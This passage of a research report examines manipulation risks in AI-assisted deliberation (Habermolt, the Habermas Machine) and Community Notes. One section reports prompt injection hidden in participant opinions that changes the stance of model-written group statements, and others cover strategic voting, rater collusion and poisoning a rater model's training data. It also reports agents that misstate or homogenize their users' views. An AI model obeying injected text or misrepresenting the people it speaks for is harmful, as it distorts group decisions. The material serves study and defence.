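In November 2025, the Napolitan Institute (2025) reported that 94% of respondents felt represented in the conversation. That is encouraging, but the organizers reported it themselves, and no comparison group saw statements written in another way. The organizer explained in Townhall (2026) that the last step was a vote on statements for a Declaration of American Ideals. Jigsaw planned to share the final declaration in July 2026, for the country's 250th anniversary.

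When the AI company Anthropic drew on public input to write principles for a language model, it dropped some statements because too few people agreed with them overall, and others for lack of consensus. An organizer who publishes a list of agreed statements could include the dropped statements and their votes alongside it, so that readers can see where people disagree.

### Habermolt: agents that deliberate for their users

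Habermolt is the furthest of these platforms from direct human voting. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that deliberates on the user's behalf. Habermolt borrows the single group statement and the Schulze method from the Habermas Machine, and Michiel Bakker worked on both systems.

The agent first interviews its user and keeps notes on what the user values. It regularly checks the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows enough to take part. It writes a short opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the statements that agents have proposed. The user doesn't need to be present, or even know that the deliberation exists.

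When a new statement arrives after many agents have ranked the others, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking until that agent reconsiders. This crude form of vote estimation puts late statements at a disadvantage. If most agents have the current winner in the top half of their rankings, the new statement loses to it by default. Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in each deliberation, so agents may never have replaced many of these placeholder positions.

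At the time of the paper, Habermolt had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. But of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote or may never have checked it.

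The few corrections users made suggest that satisfaction isn't the whole explanation. Users softened claims their agents had put too strongly, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting", and added considerations the agents had left out. One user couldn't understand the opinion the agent had written. A correction normally updates the agent's notes, but it doesn't change what the agent has already submitted in similar deliberations.

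Agents working alone also wrote similar opinions. Low and colleagues used text embeddings to measure how similar the opinions within a deliberation were. The average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 when they had first interviewed the user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the language model's tendencies seem to have partly replaced the users' views.

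For each of 10 deliberations, the researchers produced one statement with each of ten methods. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, judged whether each statement represented the users better than a single draft that a model had written from all the opinions. They also scored, from 1 to 5, how easily a policymaker could act on each statement. The table shows five of the methods, with the OpenAI judge's verdict first.

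| Method | Preferred to the single draft | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 50% / 50% (by definition) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Habermolt's own winner | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| The same rankings, counted with the Bradley–Terry model | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| Best of 15 AI drafts, ranked by the agents | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Single draft with a prompt to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

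Habermolt's winners did best on representation, and changing the voting rule made little difference. The method in the fourth row, which is the closest to the Habermas Machine's search, clearly lost to a single draft. But its prompt called for 15 different policy directions, each appealing to a different coalition, so the pool probably contained few statements that everyone could accept. The single draft only had to express what the majority would endorse. The result suggests that filling a pool with variety for its own sake can hurt, but it doesn't show that a search over common-ground drafts would fail.

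The last row is more troubling. Low and colleagues conclude that specific statements are less representative, but one judge preferred the specific draft 26% of the time and the other 87%, so it is hard to know what either was measuring. The judges also relied on notes and opinions that the agents had written themselves. No user rated the statements, so the test can't show whether people felt represented.

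### Merging tables of ten

Tessler and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, a way to use the Habermas Machine with a thousand residents. Each resident would still write their own opinion. The machine would write a statement for each table of ten, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters. The idea comes from research on summarizing books, where a model that could process only about 1,500 words at a time worked through the text in pieces.

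Minority views are the first thing at risk. Suppose that a merged statement includes a view only if at least three of its ten inputs do, and that residents are seated at random. These are the chances that a view makes it into a statement at each level:

| Residents who hold the view | Table | Cluster | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 32% | 67% | 99.7% |

Merging in stages exaggerates small differences in support. A view held by 200 people almost always survives, while one held by 100 almost always disappears, and readers of the final statement can't tell how close the smaller group's view came to surviving.

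Seating can matter even more than numbers. Under the same rule, 27 people could get their view into the final statement if they sat in threes at three tables in each of three clusters, while 488 people in the worst arrangement could not. Random seating makes both extremes very unlikely, but seating people by neighborhood or friendship would not be random.

At the second stage, tables vote instead of individuals. A table whose members barely accepted their statement would count as much as one whose members loved theirs, unless the system passed on how strongly they supported it. The rater model would also have to predict how a table would vote, although it learned from individuals. If each merger kept the support of 90% of the people who had endorsed the previous statement, about 73% of the original supporters would remain after three mergers.

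Proposals can also get vaguer at each stage. One table might agree on a late bus to the hospital, its cluster on better evening buses, and the whole thousand on better transport.

Some of these losses are avoidable, because only the drafting has to happen in stages. The rater model reads one person's opinion at a time, so it could score the final drafts against all 1,000 original paragraphs. For 16 drafts, it would make 16,000 predictions, which takes little computation for a small model. The simulated election would then count every resident once, wherever they sat. The residents themselves could also vote on the winning draft.

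## Evidence on manipulation by participants and raters

Suppose the member who opposes all new taxes understands how the system works and wants the group to reject the tax on sugary drinks. They could submit an opinion more extreme than their real one. When the group votes on the finalists, they could mark down a statement they would actually accept. Or they could give false ratings in earlier sessions, so that a rater model trained on those ratings wrongly predicts that people like them will hate such statements.

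Voting theorists have studied false votes extensively, but false opinions and false training data much less. Most of the other evidence comes from simulations and from attacks that researchers wrote themselves.

### Exaggerated ratings and strategic rankings

Suppose the five members rate two statements on the seven-point scale. The first statement supports the tax if the money pays for school dentists, and the second calls for clearer labels instead. The tax opponent would honestly rate them 3 and 5, but reports 1 and 7.

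| Member's main concern | Tax for dentists | Labels, no tax |
|---|---|---|
| Children's teeth | 7 | 4 |
| The cost to the poor | 5 | 4 |
| Money for the health service | 6 | 4 |
| No new taxes | 3 (reports 1) | 5 (reports 7) |
| Being told what to drink | 4 | 5 |
| Average of honest ratings | **5.0** | 4.4 |
| Average with the exaggeration | 4.6 | **4.8** |

When the winner is chosen by average score, one person's exaggeration changes the result. In a majority vote, the tax statement wins by 3 to 2 with or without the exaggeration, because the tax opponent already preferred the labels and exaggerating that preference doesn't add a vote. The Schulze method also picks the tax statement in both cases.

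Rankings don't prevent all strategic voting, though. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any voting rule that involves no chance, lets at least three options win, and doesn't let one voter decide every outcome. Under any such rule, a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, as Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*.

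The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, is easy to manipulate. If the pool also contains two weak drafts that all five members rank below the other two, and places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the tax statement beats the labels statement by 13 points to 12. If the tax opponent then moves the tax statement from second place to last, it drops to 11 points and the labels statement wins. With 16 drafts, the same move could take up to 14 points from a rival, so a larger pool gives a dishonest voter more power. This is a drawback of Chooi and colleagues' suggestion to use Borda scores to choose among the drafts that survive every veto.

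The Schulze method is harder to exploit here, since three of the five members still rank the tax statement above the labels, but it isn't immune. In the earlier example with nine voters, P won although R beat it by 5 to 4. Suppose four of those voters rank the statements P, Q, R, three rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, P, Q. If the three who prefer Q pretend to prefer R to Q, R beats both rivals by 5 to 4 and wins, which gives those three their second choice instead of their last.

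Chooi and colleagues' algorithm picks voters at random, so this theorem doesn't cover it. A voter may still gain by lying, for example by vetoing a popular rival draft and leaving the worst one for someone else to remove.

People can't vote strategically with any confidence unless they have some idea of how others will vote. Members of the Habermas Machine's groups wrote and voted privately, which makes strategic voting harder. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment in which over 100,000 neural networks learned to manipulate elections with limited information. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was comparatively difficult.

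Their own benchmark tests whether chat models vote strategically, which matters for platforms such as Habermolt, where AI agents rank statements for their users. It consists of 600 small elections, and a program checks every possible ballot to see whether a voter could gain by lying. So far they have published only reference scores for simple strategies, not results for language models. Neither project involved human voters.

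### One paragraph with two uses

The theorem assumes a fixed set of options, but in a search over AI-written drafts, each person's paragraph affects both the drafts and that person's predicted votes on them.

Rankings therefore remove only part of the reward for exaggerating. Suppose the writer would normally propose the tax for dentists in half of its drafts. The tax opponent writes that any tax on food or drink is unacceptable, and the share falls to one draft in twenty. A pool of 16 drafts then has a 44% chance of leaving out the compromise, in which case no voting rule can select it.

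Exaggeration could also backfire. The writer might not try to satisfy someone with an extreme opinion and aim its drafts at the other four members instead. If the rater model predicts that this person would give every draft the lowest score, they have no influence over which draft wins under an averaging rule.

A participant who lies can change their own predicted votes and the drafts on offer, but can't directly change the predicted votes of other members, because the rater model takes in one person's paragraph at a time.

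Two features that help honest participants could also help dishonest ones. If people can correct the predictions made about them, as Tessler and colleagues suggest, a strategic participant could enter a false ranking directly. If minority opinions gained weight after the critique round because dissatisfied members write more criticism, a fairly content member may gain by complaining.

Tessler and colleagues don't report that participants overstated their views, and participants had little reason to, because the statements had no consequences. Without recruiting anyone, researchers could measure how much exaggerating might help a participant by rewriting one published opinion per group in stronger terms, without changing its position, and rerunning the drafting and the simulated election. To find out whether people would exaggerate, they could pay some participants a bonus when the final statement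 matches a position those participants had stated privately beforehand.

### Instructions hidden in opinions

A participant can also put an instruction to the language model inside their opinion, which is called prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, using 62 policy questions and seven language models, most of them small.

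Each model wrote a group statement from the real opinions, then another after the researchers replaced one opinion with an attack. A classifier labeled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing or ambiguous. The main measure was how often the label changed, whether or not in the direction the attacker wanted. The comparison included only cases where the original statement matched the majority's view.

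Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. When the attack favored the proposal, 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of statements against it switched to agreement. Attacks in the other direction moved 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of favorable ones to disagreement. In nearly every model, attacks worked more often when they favored the positions of right-wing unionist parties than when they favored those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

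Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | Statements whose stance changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| The filter, plus reducing each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Both, plus training the writer to count the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

The filter caught over 99% of the attacks, yet nearly half of the statements still changed. The instructions can't have caused most of those changes, because the model never received them. Deleting the attack left the group with one fewer opinion, and small models are bad at working out what the majority thinks. The 57.9% probably includes many such errors too. A useful control would replace the same opinion with an ordinary one that takes the attacker's side. Comparing the two results would show how much an instruction adds to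 the effect of lying about one's opinion.

The full set of defences also changed the stance of about 15% of statements when nobody had attacked. Reducing opinions to lists can lose nuance. The training rewards the model for matching the majority, which makes attacks easier to resist, but a system designed for cross-group approval sometimes has to depart from what the majority would have written. An earlier version of the study, *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus* (2025), used a different training method, which helped significantly but gave limited protection to ambiguous statements.

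These tests used single drafts, without a rater model or an election. A search might resist attacks better, because the other four members' predicted votes should count against a draft that ignores their opinions. If attacks succeeded independently on 57.9% of drafts, they would affect all 16 drafts in only about one pool in 6,000. But all 16 drafts come from the same opinions, so an attack that works on one will probably work on many, though nobody has tested this. Members could also use their own votes and criticisms to reject a statement that has obviously gone wrong.

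The filter flagged none of the participants' own opinions, so there is no sign that anyone in the original experiments tried such an attack. A public consultation with something at stake might attract attackers. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published filter and write text to get past it, so this filter's near-perfect detection rate may not last.

### How many raters it takes to suppress a note

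On Community Notes, the main concern is groups of people who agree to rate notes dishonestly. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, then ran the ratings through X's published scoring code. They had set each note's true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

In one test, colluding raters marked down helpful notes that leaned to one side and rated all other notes honestly. When about 5% of raters did this, the targeted notes began to fare worse than the others. When about 20% did, X's code rejected essentially every helpful note in the targeted group. The share of all targeted notes that it would have displayed fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes on the other side were hardly affected.

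Colluders had to make up between 5% and 19% of raters to suppress 90% of the targeted helpful notes, depending on how the honest raters behaved. They needed fewer when honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side.

Truong and colleagues also simulated uncoordinated saboteurs who marked down all helpful notes, whichever way the notes leaned. Once these saboteurs made up about 12% of raters and lied at every opportunity, the algorithm displayed no helpful notes.

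X's code includes a filter that ignores raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. It removed most saboteurs when they were fairly rare. Once they made up more than about 12% of raters, they influenced so many verdicts that their ratings began to look accurate.

Even a small number of coordinated raters may be able to pass the filter. About 38% of the simulated notes were helpful, and half of those were targets, so a colluder lied about roughly one note in five. If all ratings counted equally and the honest ones matched the verdicts, a colluder would match the verdicts about 81% of the time. A saboteur who lied about every helpful note would match them only 62% of the time and fail the filter.

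These percentages are hard to translate into a number of people. Truong and colleagues calibrated the simulation with data from about 1.15 million raters, 5% of whom would be nearly 58,000 people. But the simulation spread colluders across all the notes, whereas a real campaign can send everyone to the same one. In the 2026 field data, the median human-written note had 23 raters, 20% of whom would be about five people. A few dozen organized contributors might therefore be able to suppress one note, even though they could not disable the whole system.

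The algorithm also makes many mistakes without any colluders. It failed to display 30 to 40% of helpful notes in the baseline simulation, but only 1.3% in a smaller one where every rater rated every note. More ratings per note would therefore reduce these errors, and would also make it harder for five people to influence the result.

### Why promoting a note is harder

Truong and colleagues didn't simulate raters who try to get bad notes displayed. The scoring formula makes this harder, because X requires approval from people with different points of view, and a group at one end of the viewpoint line can't supply that alone. The group would need to recruit people at the other end or run accounts with a record of rating like the other side.

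The same requirement for cross-group support makes notes easier to suppress, since any side can withhold its support. Any system that looks for cross-group approval has this problem to some degree, because a rule that stops one group from imposing a text on another also lets a dishonest group block a text that its members privately find acceptable.

Birdwatch's early guide *Challenges* called coordinated manipulation a "crucial risk" for open rating systems. Mohammadi and colleagues report that contributors need a verified phone number, at least six months of activity on X and a clean record of following its rules. These requirements make it slow to create large numbers of fake accounts, but they do little to stop real users from coordinating.

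X also gives more weight to contributors with a track record of identifying which notes others with different points of view will find helpful, according to the Community Notes documentation page *Contributor scores*. A rating normally counts towards someone's record only if they gave it before the note received its first verdict, which prevents people from building a good record by copying verdicts they can already see.

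However, late ratings still affect a note's status, so the timing rule lets someone join a campaign against a note already on display and help remove it with little risk to their own record.

Random sampling would deal with campaigns more directly. If a platform asks randomly chosen contributors to rate a note and relies on their ratings, organizers can't direct their followers to rate it. If colluders make up 1% of all contributors, the chance that a random sample of 20 includes three or more of them is about one in a thousand. The difficulty is getting sampled contributors to respond, particularly when most notes already have too few ratings.

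A platform could also watch for sudden drops in the share of one side's notes that succeed. Truong and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which side each note is on, and that the algorithm's own estimates can be inaccurate. They suggest checking those estimates against an outside source.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, advises against introducing community notes in crises and long conflicts, where armed groups or governments might manipulate the ratings to make propaganda look legitimate. In a submission to the board, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025) notes that X has published an explanation of how it counters coordinated manipulation and low-quality contributions.

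### Campaigns by real raters

Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found people organizing such campaigns. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes Shadow of Ezra, a channel on the messaging app Telegram with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025, the channel's X account claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy could be heard in a recording using "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. A note refuting this reached helpful status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about 24 hours later the note lost its status and disappeared from public view.

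The researchers found at least twenty other appeals by this channel and another called The General. People have evidently tried to manipulate the ratings, but it is less clear how often they succeed. Notes can also lose their status when more people rate them honestly, and the report doesn't establish how many subscribers were contributors or how many followed the request. X publishes its ratings data, so researchers could compare ratings from before and after each appeal with those on similar notes that nobody had campaigned against.

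The partisan rating that Mohammadi and colleagues describe is better documented, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because people may sincerely find their opponents' notes less convincing. The scoring formula can correct for a consistent partisan lean, but it is less able to correct for someone who rates fairly most of the time and lies only when a particular note matters.

### False ratings as training data

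A last-minute appeal on Telegram would not change a simulated jury's votes, because no one can lobby its jurors. But the jury's predictions are based on real people's past ratings, which may have been dishonest.

The Habermas Machine's developers controlled the risk of manipulation fairly well by training the rater model on data from recruited participants before the final experiments, so someone who joined a later session couldn't change what the model had learned. The Supernotes model learned from public Community Notes ratings, which any contributor can add to. Its training set had about 1.7 million ratings, so a campaign of 1,000 people who each gave 17 false ratings would have supplied 1% of the data.

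A campaign could still do harm by concentrating on one subject. Suppose the training data contain 100 ratings of vaccine notes from people at one point on the viewpoint line, and 70 of them are "helpful". If 20 colluders at the same point add one "not helpful" rating each, the share falls from 70% to 58%. The model represents each rater by only two numbers, so it would also lower its predictions for the honest people at that point. Choosing jurors at random wouldn't help, because the colluders would already have changed the predicted votes of honest jurors.

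X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, could be affected in a similar way. If a group quickly marked down its notes on one subject, the writer could withdraw them. It might also start to avoid the subject, because it compares each new note with its recent failures. The effect could continue for a while after the group stopped.

None of the studies described here has tested this kind of attack on a rater model for group statements or notes. Researchers could do so fairly easily by adding false ratings to a copy of the public data, retraining the model, and counting how many are needed before the simulated jury chooses a different draft. They could then repeat the test after removing raters with poor track records, to see whether X's existing filter would also protect the predictions.
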